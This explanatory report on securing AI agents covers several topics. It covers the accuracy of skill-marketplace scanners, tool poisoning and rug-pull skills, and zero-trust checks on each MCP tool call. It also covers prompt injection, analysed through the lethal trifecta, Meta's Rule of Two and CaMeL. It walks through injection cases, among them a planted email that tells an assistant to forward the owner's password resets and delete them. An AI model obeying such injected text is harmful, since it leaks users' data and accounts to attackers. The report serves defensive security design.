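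Since 1 June, ClawHub has also worked with NVIDIA to screen skills. Its own reviewer, ClawScan, now combines the three scanners' results with information about the publisher and issues a single verdict. ClawHub also has fewer new skills to screen. Xiong and Zhang found that new listings peaked in March and had fallen to a fraction of that level by May. Digital signing of skills is still only a proposal in the pipeline that Koc and colleagues describe.

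### How accurate are the scanners?

Xiong and Zhang ran the best independent test of ClawHub's scanners. Two people with security experience examined 180 skills without seeing the scan results, then settled their disagreements and decided which skills deserved human review. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's Skill Scanner on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills.

| Scanner | Test | Problem skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
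|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's language-model scanner | Xiong and Zhang | 61% | 19% |
| ClawHub's pattern rules | Xiong and Zhang | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | Xiong and Zhang | 25% | 15% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco, with a small language model added | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 85% | 67% |

The two tests had different standards. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers flagged any concrete concern, including privacy risks, so a malware database was unlikely to catch everything they did. Xiong and Zhang also drew their 180 skills from only 276 whose exact files they could reproduce, and those may not resemble the rest of the marketplace. Even so, the reviewers judged that about 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged deserved review, which is the most useful figure for an owner who sees only clean scan results.

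Adding a language model made Cisco's scanner worse on both measures, but the test used a small model running locally, and a stronger one might do better.

Developers report much higher accuracy for their own products. The scanner in *Scan Before You Install* (2026) caught 95% of problem skills on one benchmark and flagged 7% of harmless ones. According to *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), Snyk claims to catch 90–100% with no false alarms on 100 benign skills. These studies include no independent confirmation of either result, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) warns that synthetic benchmarks understate how hard real skills are to classify.

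### A false alarm about a security guide

The repackaged SlowMist guide on skills.sh shows how such errors happen. Snyk's scanner rated it critical because it treated links in the guide's examples as dangerous downloads, although one of them points to example.com, an address reserved for documentation.

Two other scanners examined the same skill within minutes, on 16 May 2026. Gen's Agent Trust Hub described the commands containing the links as examples for the agent to catch, but still rated the skill high risk and listed the links as code that the skill downloads and runs. Socket issued only a low-severity warning and judged the skill a risky administrative guide "rather than malware". The three scanners rated the same skill differently, and Socket's rating, the mildest, was the most accurate. A day later, Snyk also gave a critical rating to a second repackaging, published under the original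 title, *openclaw-security-practice-guide*.

Security guides are especially prone to false alarms because they have to quote what they warn about. On ClawHub, ClawScan held another security skill for human review because it contained a phrase typical of prompt injection, although the reviewing model had found the skill benign. Scanners can also flag ordinary skills. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which presents a library of skills for researchers, describes rules against data theft that flag a skill for reading its own key and calling its own service.

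### What does a flag mean?

The chance that a flagged skill is malicious depends heavily on how rare malicious skills are. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills and 1% are malicious. At the detection and false-positive rates in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Cisco's scanner would flag 91 of the 100 malicious skills. It would also flag 5,445 (55%) of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 91 of its 5,536 flags, or 1.6%, would be correct.

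In general, if *p* is the share of malicious skills, *d* the share of them that the scanner catches and *f* the share of harmless skills that it flags, then:

```
chance that a flagged skill is malicious = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)
```

The table applies this to Cisco's scanner and to the one in *Scan Before You Install*, using its developers' own figures.

| Share of skills that are malicious | Cisco: chance that a flag is correct | *Scan Before You Install*: chance that a flag is correct |
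|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in a balanced test set | 62% | 93% |
| 12%, as in Koi's audit | 18% | 65% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 12% |
| 0.16%, as in Liu and colleagues | 0.3% | 2.1% |

A scanner can therefore do very well on a test set and still produce mostly false alarms on a marketplace. Snyk's result of no false alarms came from only 100 benign skills, so the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, there would be roughly 300 false alarms for every 16 malicious skills in the bottom row.

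Cisco's scanner probably does better in practice than the table suggests, because Holzbauer and colleagues found that it flagged 16.7% of the ClawHub skills they scanned. But if 0.16% of skills are malicious, then out of 10,000 skills, 16 would be malicious and the scanner would flag 1,670, so at most about 1% of the flagged skills would be malicious.

In the bottom row, a skill flagged by the scanner in *Scan Before You Install* is still about 13 times as likely to be malicious as it was before the scan, while one flagged by Cisco's is less than twice as likely. An owner installing a single skill should look into a flag from either scanner, since checking a false alarm takes some reading time and missing a malicious skill could expose every password on the machine. A marketplace can't have people read thousands of flagged skills, so ClawHub sensibly blocks only the few with a malicious verdict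 and puts a warning on the rest. But users who see a warning on more than a third of all skills will probably learn to ignore it.

### Poisoned descriptions

Tool poisoning means hiding harmful instructions in a tool's description, which becomes part of the model's input. The tool's code can be harmless, so checking it against a malware database would find no match.

In a rare measurement, *Exposed by Design* (2026) found about 640 active MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. Its audit of 414 of them produced 47 findings of tool poisoning. A finding doesn't show that anyone exploited the weakness or was harmed.

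*MalSkillBench* documents a similar attack in two real skills, moltbookagent and publish-dist. Each used its manifest, the file that describes a skill to the agent, to redefine the agent's identity and goals. Liu and colleagues found that 84% of the harmful elements in their 157 malicious skills were in `SKILL.md`, the same kind of file, and only 8.5% were in program code.

### Tools that change after approval

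A tool can also be harmless when reviewed and turn harmful later, which security researchers call a rug pull. The malicious updates to Cline replaced the software, which pinning a version defends against. But a skill that fetches its content from elsewhere can change without any update.

Unit 42 found such a skill, money-radar, on ClawHub. It claimed to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any financial question, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, so an owner who checked the advice on the first day could get different advice a month later. The installed files stayed the same, so their fingerprints would still match and ClawHub's daily rescan would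 read the same package.

Ownership can also change. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills in two directories that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects. One of the skills had 2,032 downloads. Anyone who registered the old account names could have put new files at the same addresses, so the researchers reserved the names to prevent this. ClawHub is less exposed because it hosts its own copies, whereas the two directories sent users to GitHub for the current files.

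## What does zero trust require when an agent calls a tool?

A tool that was harmless at installation can later change owners or fetch new content, so an organisation also needs to check each call when it is made. Zero trust is an established design for such checks. The joint government guidance refers readers to *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That publication defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each access request on a network that the organisation treats as already compromised.

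### NIST's model

Older networks concentrate their defences at the edge. Anyone who logs in or breaks in can reach many systems, and an intruder can move from one to the next. Under zero trust, a request from the office network gets the same scrutiny as one from outside.

A policy decision point decides whether to allow each request, and a policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine and a policy administrator. The engine makes and logs the decision, using the organisation's rules and outside information such as reports of current threats. The administrator carries out the decision by instructing the enforcement point and generating any credential the session needs. According to ColorTokens' *Zero Trust Architecture*, the enforcement point is often split between software on the caller's machine and a gateway in front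 of the resource.

Rose and colleagues compare this arrangement to an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and everyone in the terminal is then treated as equally trustworthy. The checkpoint can't apply rules to anything that happens behind it, so the area behind it should be as small as possible and the checks should be close to whatever they protect. Signing in to an AI assistant in the morning is a checkpoint of this kind. If nothing checks the assistant's calls afterwards, the trusted area includes every mailbox, database and payment service it can reach.

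The publication lists seven tenets. The second column below applies them to an agent that answers customer support tickets.

| Tenet | Applied to a support agent |
|---|---|
| Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect | This includes the customer database, each MCP server and the agent's stored memory |
| Network location earns no trust | A call from inside the company needs the same checks as one from outside |
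| Access is per session, with the least privilege the task needs | Access to delivery records doesn't carry over to billing |
| Policy is dynamic | A decision can depend on the time, the software version and recent behaviour |
| The organisation monitors the security of all its devices and software | An agent with a known flaw in its harness can lose access until someone fixes it |
| Authentication and authorisation come before access and continue during it | A request for a new resource, or unusual activity, can trigger another check |
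| The organisation collects information and uses it to improve security | Records of past calls help it tighten the rules |

Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach, and they expect most organisations to run zero trust alongside older defences for some time. Their definition refers to individual requests, but the third tenet allows a check per session, which they say could mean only "sometime recently". That is reasonable for a person, since someone who signed in ten minutes ago is probably still the same person. But an agent can read hundreds of documents in that time, and any of them could change what it does next. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners set a stricter rule for agents. They want a central policy decision point to verify identity and authorisation for each request, and they want agents to give fresh cryptographic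 proof of identity before every privileged call.

### What changes when the caller is an agent

NIST's model already covers applications and other non-human callers, so agents fit into it. But an agent acts for somebody else, and a system that checks only the agent's identity or only that person's can easily make a bad decision. In the agencies' patching scenario, for example, nothing checked whether the insider who asked for the firewall logs to be cleaned up had the right to do that.

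If an agent uses a person's own login, no one can tell from the records which of them acted. The agencies instead want each agent to have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates, in a trusted registry. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and administrators should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. *The Agentic Trust Framework*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, adds that an agent's identity should include an owner, a documented purpose and a machine-readable list of its capabilities. An owner matters because someone has to answer for the agent when it behaves unexpectedly.

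With both identities available, the decision point can apply a simple rule:

```
allow a call only if the user may do it
                 AND the agent may do it
                 AND the task needs it
```

Suppose a support worker may read and edit all 40,000 customer accounts, the support agent may read any account but edit none, and the current ticket concerns one customer. The agent can then read only that customer's account, whereas with the worker's login it could have read and edited all 40,000.

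Agents can also pass work to other agents. The agencies say an agent should delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Otherwise, an agent with narrow access could hand a job to one with broader access, and the receiving agent couldn't check whether anyone had authorised it. The agencies also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

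What an agent reads can also alter its plan. If nobody has modified a conventional program's code, you can predict much of what it will do. The agencies recommend attestation for agents, in which the agent proves that it is running the expected code. This can expose a tampered harness but not prompt injection, which changes the model's input, not the code. Behavioural checks are also harder for agents, because an agent may act differently even when the prompts look identical, so it is less clear what counts as unusual.

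Finally, the agencies point out that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Speed also helps attackers. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarizes Anthropic's zero-trust guide, Anthropic suggests asking whether a control makes an attack impossible or only tedious, since tedium won't stop an automated attacker that can keep trying at almost no cost. Expiring tokens and missing network paths pass this test, while rate limits and codes sent by text message fail it. The government agencies do recommend rate limits, to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious ones. Both positions make sense, because a rate limit won't prevent one fraudulent payment but can keep an agent from making a thousand before anyone checks.

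### One call from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks why her parcel went to an old address, and a support worker gives the agent her ticket, number 4821. The agent has to read one customer account to answer. The following design combines the agencies' recommendations with NIST's components, and its names and values are invented.

The worker signs in and assigns the ticket. The ticket system records who asked for the work and what it covers, then signs the record so that later changes can be detected. The agencies recommend integrity checks like this for task definitions. Without the signed record, a sentence in the customer's message could mislead the model and also widen the official task, and every later check would compare the agent's calls with the attacker's version of the task.

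An identity service then issues a token that names the worker, the ticket and the agent's runtime (the particular running copy of the harness). The runtime must first prove that it holds the agent's registered key and runs the expected code, which stops an impostor from taking the ticket under the agent's name. If the token works only together with the runtime's key, someone who steals only the token can't use it. An ordinary bearer token works for whoever holds it.

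The task token doesn't open any account by itself. The harness has to exchange it for a credential that covers one resource and one action:

```json
{
  "user": "support-worker-17",
  "agent": "ticket-agent-03",
  "task": "ticket-4821",
  "server": "https://accounts.example.com",
  "action": "read_account",
  "customer": "9920",
  "valid_for_seconds": 120
}
```

In NIST's terms, the policy engine approves the exchange and the policy administrator produces the credential. A thief who copies the credential gets at most two minutes of read access to one account, whereas a permanent key to the account system could expose every customer until someone notices. The agencies want temporary credentials that expire when the job ends instead of permanent secrets. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* describes a stricter design that keeps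 credentials away from the agent. The system creates a secret when a call needs one and inserts it into the connection, so an attacker who controls the agent can't copy it.

Next, the harness sends the call through a gateway, which serves as the policy enforcement point. For an MCP server, the request might look like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: accounts.example.com
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
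MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_account
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_account",
            "arguments": {"customer": "9920"}}}
```

The gateway checks with the decision point whether this agent, working on this ticket, may make this call. If the model tries to call `delete_account` instead, the gateway blocks it. The two `Mcp-` headers, which appear in a sample request in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update*, identify the request as a tool call and name the tool. The customer's number is in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can't restrict the agent to one account. The gateway also has to confirm that the headers match the body. Otherwise, it might approve a harmless tool while the server runs another. A similar flaw let OpenClaw evaluate one version of a command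 and execute a different one.

The account system then runs its own check, confirming that the credential names this system, has not expired and covers customer 9920. This second check is needed because a caller inside the company network might have found a route around the gateway, or an administrator might have misconfigured the gateway. Without it, the account system would accept any request that reached it.

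Finally, the system logs the worker, the agent, the ticket, the decision and what happened to the account. The Identity Defined Security Alliance recommends a record that links the original prompt to the policy decision and the resulting action. The agencies want agents to have no write access to logs and tool results to be human-readable. In their procurement scenario, a log that also recorded the task could have shown payments that matched no request. Logging doesn't prevent the first bad payment, but it makes a pattern of bad payments much easier to find.

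### Why an earlier approval is not enough

In the agencies' scenario about a support agent with a third-party scheduling component, one weakness is the component's broad access. Another is that the system checked permissions at start-up and the agent relied on the stored results from then on. After an attacker compromised the component, the agent could still call sensitive account-management functions that should have required a check on every request.

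A start-up check can establish that the support agent may use the account system, but not that a particular call belongs to ticket 4821, because the ticket doesn't exist yet. When the attacker later uses the agent to change an unrelated account, the start-up approval still allows the call. A decision point that checks each call could compare it with the open ticket and refuse it.

Repeating a check is useful only when the decision takes account of the current task or of something that may have changed, such as a security alert, a component's place in the registry or the worker's job. If the decision point considers only the agent's name and a fixed list of permissions, it will give the same answer to the same request every time, so repeating the check adds delay without adding protection.

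Checking every call also has drawbacks. Each decision takes time, and if the decision point fails, the work that depends on it either stops or continues unchecked. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that organisations must balance security against availability, usability and cost. One compromise is to store approvals for a short time, but the acceptable time is much shorter for an agent than for a person. Suppose a person makes one request every ten seconds and an agent makes five per second. If the system keeps a stale approval for five minutes, the person can make 30 more requests and the agent 1,500. To limit the agent to 30, the approval would have to expire after six seconds.

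Access tokens raise the same issue. A token that is valid for an hour is a stored approval for that hour, unless the resource consults the decision point again when it receives the token. Checking on every call that the token is genuine confirms the earlier approval, but not whether the decision point would still approve the access now. Low-risk reads can reasonably rely on a token for a few minutes, while a refund or an account deletion should get a new decision.

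### What MCP requires, and what it leaves open

How MCP handles tokens affects many agents. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits. MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth, a widely used method for giving one program limited access to another without sharing a password.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains the current rules. The MCP client, which is part of the harness, first calls the MCP server without a token. The server rejects the call and returns the location of the authorisation server, the service that issues tokens for it. The MCP server should also list the scopes, or named permissions, that the request needs. The client then opens the authorisation server's page in a browser so that the user can approve access. The client must include the token it receives in every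 request, and the MCP server must validate it.

Each token is valid for only one server. When the client asks for a token, it must name the server it intends to use, and each server must reject tokens meant for any other. Suppose an employee's agent connects to a travel-booking server and a payroll server. If the travel server turns out to be malicious, it can't use the token it received to read salaries from the payroll server.

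A server must not pass the token onward either. If the travel server needs data from an airline, it has to get a separate token from the airline's authorisation server, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). Otherwise, one stolen token could open every service along the chain. Some servers forward requests to an outside service under one shared identity. The protocol requires these servers to get the user's consent for each newly registered client. This protects against the confused deputy problem, in which an unknown client benefits from consent that the user gave to a different client.

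A client must name the intended MCP server in its request even if the authorisation server doesn't support that field, but the token is bound to the named server only if the authorisation server acts on the field. The MCP server must still verify that the token was issued for it. An operator should therefore test this check by sending the server a valid token for a different server and confirming that it refuses.

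Further rules protect the sign-in process. An attacker who runs one authorisation server might try to make a client send it a code or token from a legitimate one. To prevent this, the client records which authorisation server it is using and checks that the response names the same one. Authorisation servers "should" include their name but don't yet have to, although the protocol's maintainers expect to make this compulsory. Clients must also use a one-time secret that makes an intercepted sign-in code useless to anyone else, and must stop if the authorisation server doesn't support this. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) adds that a client can't reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another.

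The protocol is less strict about access that grows during a task. Suppose an agent has permission to read files and then tries to write one. The server should refuse and name the missing permission, and the client can ask for a new token. The new request should also include all the permissions the client requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. This avoids repeated sign-in prompts, but the token accumulates permissions over a long task. The agencies, however, want any elevated rights removed as soon as a sub-task ends. An operator can follow both by giving sensitive sub-tasks their own short-lived tokens instead of adding permissions to the main one.

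MCP leaves several decisions to the operator:

- Authorisation is optional, so an MCP server can follow the protocol and still accept calls from anyone.
- The rules are for servers that clients reach over the web. Servers that run as local programs and communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment instead, where skills and other software may also be able to read them.
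- The protocol doesn't specify how the authorisation server works internally, including how it decides who gets a token.
- Authorisation servers should issue short-lived tokens, but they don't have to, and the protocol sets no maximum lifetime.
- Tokens carry scopes, not tasks. A permission such as `files:read` can cover every file on the server, so limits for one ticket or customer have to come from the server or the gateway.

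The first of these gaps occurs in practice. The news site Forkast reports that Trend Micro found 492 MCP servers exposed to the network without authentication or encryption, giving access to 1,402 tools. Rules for handling tokens don't protect these servers, because they don't require tokens.

The July 2026 revision also made the protocol stateless, so each request carries the information needed to process it and the server no longer has to look up a protocol session. This suits zero trust, since the server treats each request on its own. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement says that gateways can route traffic by the method header instead of inspecting each message in depth. The security company Akamai says the change removes the old risk of an attacker taking over someone's session, but warns that applications now have to manage their own record of what a user is doing. If a travel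 application identifies a half-finished booking by a number and doesn't check whose booking it is, a user with a valid token may be able to open someone else's.

### Anthropic's tiers and the state of standards

Organisations can't introduce all of this at once, so Anthropic's zero-trust guide sorts its controls into three tiers by organisational maturity and risk tolerance. The tier names vary by source: Anthropic's announcement gives Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, while Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* and the Identity Defined Security Alliance both give Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. Because "Advanced" is the middle tier in one list and the top tier in the other, a company that writes it into a contract should list the controls it means.

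Pomerium, which sells access-control software, describes Foundation as the minimum and enough only for small teams. Most organisations should aim for the middle tier, and the top tier is for regulated industries, national security and other cases where a breach would be especially serious. Each tier builds on the one below. According to the Identity Defined Security Alliance, the guide calls for replacing permanent credentials with short-lived ones that refresh automatically, even at Foundation level. This is demanding for an owner whose agent keeps its keys in a settings file, but it is the change that does most to limit the damage from a stolen key.

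The guide also has an eight-phase plan for putting the controls in place. It covers identity, access scoping, sandboxing, input and output controls, and memory safeguards, according to Anthropic's announcement, which does not list the phases. jc-aiwiki reports that only eight of the guide's 34 pages are freely available, and that these do not include the plan or the detailed tables. It also quotes fragments of the later pages, in which Anthropic recommends checking authorisation at every step when several agents work together, instead of assuming that the first agent had permission.

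*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* criticizes the guide's eight-phase plan for restating existing zero-trust ideas without references. It also disputes the claim that all US federal agencies must adopt zero trust by 2027. Civilian agencies had initial goals for 2024, and the Department of Defense has to complete 91 specific activities by 2027, with further goals for 2032. None of these deadlines requires a mature system. The criticism affects the guide's authority as a source, but short-lived credentials and narrow access are still useful.

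Standards for agents are at an early stage, and the joint government guidance calls them immature. NIST's 2020 publication predates today's agents, but NIST has since started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. MCP's authorisation rules cite several finished specifications from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and two drafts, OAuth 2.1 and the preferred method for identifying clients. OpenAI cites an individual draft on authenticating agents, which is at an even earlier stage.

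A company can use its existing access systems to give agents identities, shorten the life of its tokens and add gateways without waiting for standards to settle. Tabata argues that MCP's latest changes introduce no fundamentally new concepts and mostly apply practices that companies already use for other software. The missing standards matter more when agents from different companies have to work together, because the companies need a shared way to verify each agent's identity and whom it represents.

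### Can these checks recognise a manipulated agent?

Suppose the message in ticket 4821 contains hidden text that causes the agent to misuse its access. Every identity check still passes, because the worker is real, the agent is in the registry, its code is unmodified and its credential is only seconds old. Zero trust can't prevent an agent from misusing legitimate permissions just by checking them more often.

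*Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, a commentary on the guide, accepts the value of strong identities and short-lived credentials but argues that they leave open the main question of what one agent may do in one action, for one instance of a task and with one set of data. Setting these limits, known as task-scoped authority, is the best reply to the objection. The decision point doesn't have to detect whether the agent has been manipulated if it can determine that reading customer 5513's record is unrelated to ticket 4821.

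One hostile message could expose 40,000 accounts if the support agent has standing access, but only one account if its access depends on the ticket. With ticket-based access, an attacker who wanted 100 accounts would need to manipulate the agent in 100 separate tickets, each about a different customer, which is slower and far easier to notice.

This works only if the attacker can't influence the source of the limits. If the agent reads the ticket and then tells the identity service which accounts it needs, a manipulated agent will request the accounts the attacker wants. Taking the customer's number from the message text carries the same risk, because the attacker wrote the message. The ticket system should get the number from the account the customer signed in with, before the model reads anything. Many businesses receive requests by ordinary email, where the sender's identity is uncertain,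 so they have to verify the customer first.

An agent can also cause harm without exceeding its permissions. The agent is allowed to read customer 9920's account and reply to the ticket. If a thief has broken into the customer's mailbox and opened the ticket, the agent could send the thief her address and order history. The company can reduce the loss by returning only the fields needed to answer a delivery question and leaving out payment details. It can't prevent the loss entirely, because a useful answer has to contain some information about the customer.

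Narrow permissions can also be unsafe in combination. An agent's task might require one credential to read a customer's account and another to look up a courier's website. If the second permission covers too many addresses, an attacker could get the agent to read the account data and then send it to a website the attacker controls. A decision point that considers each call alone would allow both. NIST's dynamic policies could include a rule that takes earlier calls into account, such as blocking new outside addresses once the agent has read customer data. But somebody has to anticipate the combination and write that rule, and it will sometimes block legitimate work.

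Task-scoped authority suits repetitive jobs best. A delivery question involves a known customer and a short list of useful actions, so a company can define the limits once and apply them to thousands of tickets. A request like "Find out why refunds rose last month" can't be limited this way, because the agent may need to look at any refund, customer or product. The company could give the agent anonymised records, or grant it read access to the refund data and block every outside connection. Apart from these measures, the company must choose between permissions too narrow for the job and permissions broad enough to bring back the original risk.

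Defining tasks also takes work, and when the definitions are wrong, the agent keeps failing. A support team with hundreds of failed tickets will be tempted to grant broad access, as the organisation in the agencies' procurement scenario did. It is safer to start with a few common tasks, log every refusal and add only the permissions that turn out to be missing. This also gives the team some evidence about the limits it has set. It will need that evidence because, the agencies warn, existing tests of agent security can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real deployments.

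## Why is a trusted tool's output still untrusted?

When the assistant searches the owner's mailbox, it can check that it has reached the real mail server, and the server can check the assistant's token. Both checks can pass even when a stranger wrote the message the search returns. Authentication identifies the server that delivered the data, but it doesn't show that the text is safe to act on.

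Other tools have the same gap. A browser can make a secure connection to a page full of hostile text, and a company's own database of job applicants contains whatever the applicants typed. Checking who sent an email helps a little, but someone else may be using the sender's account, or the sender may have forwarded a stranger's text. OpenAI warns that retrieved documents and tool responses can shape an agent's behaviour as directly as a user's instructions can. It accepts that agents will read such material, and advises organisations to make sure the material can't authorise a sensitive action by itself.

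### How one approved tool leads to another

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. One message, an example from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), tells the assistant to forward the owner's password-reset emails to a stranger and then delete them. The harness runs the mailbox search and puts the results, including this message, into the model's input next to the owner's request. If the model follows the stranger's text, it outputs a call to the mail tool, and the harness sends the emails.

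Every component has worked as designed, and the owner approved both searching and sending. The stranger can now take over any account that those emails give access to, and the deletion hides the evidence. The assistant had no check on whether the outgoing email was part of what the owner had asked for. Unlike tool poisoning, this attack doesn't need a malicious tool.

Willison says the problem arises because the model can't reliably rank instructions by where they came from. He lists 14 products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route the data left by, but the model remained as likely as before to follow malicious instructions.

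Software can filter out some hostile text, but filters that looked strong against a fixed set of attacks did much worse when attackers could adapt to them, according to research summarised by Willison (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*. The rules and designs below therefore assume that some hostile text will get through and mislead the model.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls a combination of three abilities the "lethal trifecta":

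- "Access to your private data"
- "Exposure to untrusted content", which covers any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
- Any means by which the agent can "externally communicate in a way that could be used to steal your data"

If an agent can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out, an attacker can easily trick it into fetching that data and sending it to them. Removing any one of these three conditions stops the attack, because the attacker then has nothing worth stealing, no way to give the agent instructions, or no way to get the data out.

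Willison argues that removing one of the three is the only reliable way to prevent this kind of theft, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. Data can leave through a tool's web request, an image that loads automatically or a link that the user clicks, so an owner who blocks outgoing mail also needs egress control on the browser.

A single tool can supply all three abilities. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that other people could see. Researchers showed that an attacker could use an issue to make an agent disclose private material. More often, the abilities come from separate products, because MCP makes it easy to add tools from different sources. The maker of a mail tool may not know that the owner has also installed a browser, so no vendor can fix the combination.

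### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. A manipulated agent could also delete files or make payments without sending the attacker anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these harms too. Until research allows developers to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, it states, agents "must satisfy no more than two" of the following properties within a session:

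- **A:** the agent "can process untrustworthy inputs"
- **B:** it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data"
- **C:** it "can change state or communicate externally"

If a task requires all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, the agent should not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

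The rule's name comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025) reports in *Chromium Docs* that since 2019 the project's programmers have been allowed to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. They can often comply by switching to a safer language, which the browser's users never notice. An agent's developer has a harder choice, because users want all three of Meta's properties.

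### Four versions of the assistant

The two rules agree on some versions of the assistant and differ on others:

| Version of the assistant | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all mail, browses the web and sends mail without asking | All three | A, B and C: needs supervision |
| Reads all mail, but can send only to five addresses the owner chose; no browser or shell | No way out to an attacker | A and B: within the rule |
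| Researches on the web in a fresh browser; no mail, private files or saved logins | No private data | A and C: within the rule |
| Reads all mail and can move or delete messages, but can't send anything | No way out | A, B and C: needs supervision |

The main difference between the trifecta and the Rule of Two is that the Rule of Two also covers changes of state. In the last version, a hostile email can't make the assistant leak anything, but it could make it delete a year of correspondence. Willison acknowledges that the trifecta misses such cases and praises Meta for including them. Any agent with the trifecta also breaks the Rule of Two, but the reverse isn't always true.

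Willison's one objection concerns the web researcher in the third row. Meta's diagram originally marked each pair of properties as "safe". Willison pointed out that an agent with untrusted inputs and the power to change things can do harm even if it has no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B may change things freely, but only in places that don't matter to its user's security, such as a sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

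The reply resolves the objection for the user, but only if the developer classifies systems correctly. If the web researcher can post to the owner's company blog, the blog is a sensitive system and the agent has all three properties, even though everything on the blog is public. The reply does less for other people, because a web researcher with no access to the owner's accounts could still fill strangers' websites with junk. Meta lists spam among the threats that its rule does not cover, along with ordinary mistakes by the agent, excessive privileges, and false information in its answers.

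Meta describes three versions of a similar mail assistant, one for each permitted pair of properties. One version reads only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so it lacks property A. This version is the weakest of the three because it depends on nobody having broken into a friend's account. Another keeps A and B but sends new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

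Limiting the recipients is a stronger protection than asking a person to check the draft. A list of five allowed addresses applies equally to every message, but approval depends on the person checking, and paid testers in Anthropic's experiment usually let a clearly dangerous command through. Meta notes that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail, for example when users blindly confirm a warning, and recommends further layers of defence.

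An agent can also move from one pair to another during a session. For example, it might search the web with no access to private data, then give up outside communication and open the owner's files. It must give up communication permanently, because the text from the web is still in the model's input. If the agent later regained web access, an instruction in that text could make it send out the contents of the files. Under the rule's definition of C, the agent would also have to give up the ability to make harmful changes.

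### Testing tools in combination

OpenAI advises security teams to review each capability both alone and in combination, and to treat combination tests as "first-class security tests". In its main example, access to sensitive data and a way to send it outside together create a path for disclosure (the trifecta without the untrusted input). To test for prompt injection, OpenAI recommends planting harmful instructions in otherwise useful material and checking that an independent limit blocks their effect, as in its coding-agent case.

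Teams can't test every combination of tools. Three tools form three pairs, but 20 tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Using Willison's and Meta's lists, a team can mark each of the 20 tools with the properties it brings, then test only the agents that end up with all three properties. When an owner adds a tool, the team has to assess only that tool and check which properties the agent now has in total.

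Meta suggests that MCP tools could eventually declare these properties themselves, so that software could automatically allow a call, refuse it or request approval. This would work only if the declarations were truthful, and a dishonest publisher would have a strong incentive to leave one out.

Both rules classify the whole agent, which makes them easy to apply but crude. Under the Rule of Two, an assistant that has read one stranger's email needs supervision to send any message, even one unrelated to that email. A more precise method tracks which data came from the stranger and restricts only the actions that depend on it.

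### CaMeL: planning before reading

In April 2023, Willison proposed a design with two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but is never given untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Google DeepMind found a weakness in this design and addressed it in a system called CaMeL, which Willison (2025) describes in detail in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

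Suppose the owner asks the assistant: "Find the hotel's email address in my booking confirmation and send them my passport scan." The privileged model sees only this sentence and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, similar to this invented one:

```python
mail = find_email("hotel booking confirmation")
address = ask_quarantined_model(
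    "Find the hotel's email address",
    mail, output_type=EmailAddress)
scan = read_file("passport.pdf")
send_email(to=address, subject="Passport copy", attachment=scan)
```

The program is now the plan, and nothing in the mailbox can add a step to it. An interpreter, which is the software that carries out the program, runs it one line at a time:

1. It fetches the confirmation and stores it as `mail`. It also attaches a label, which CaMeL calls a capability, recording that the text came from an outside sender.
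2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the owner's password resets, the quarantined model has no tool for doing so, and the privileged model never sees the instruction. The interpreter labels `address` as untrusted too, because it derives from `mail`.
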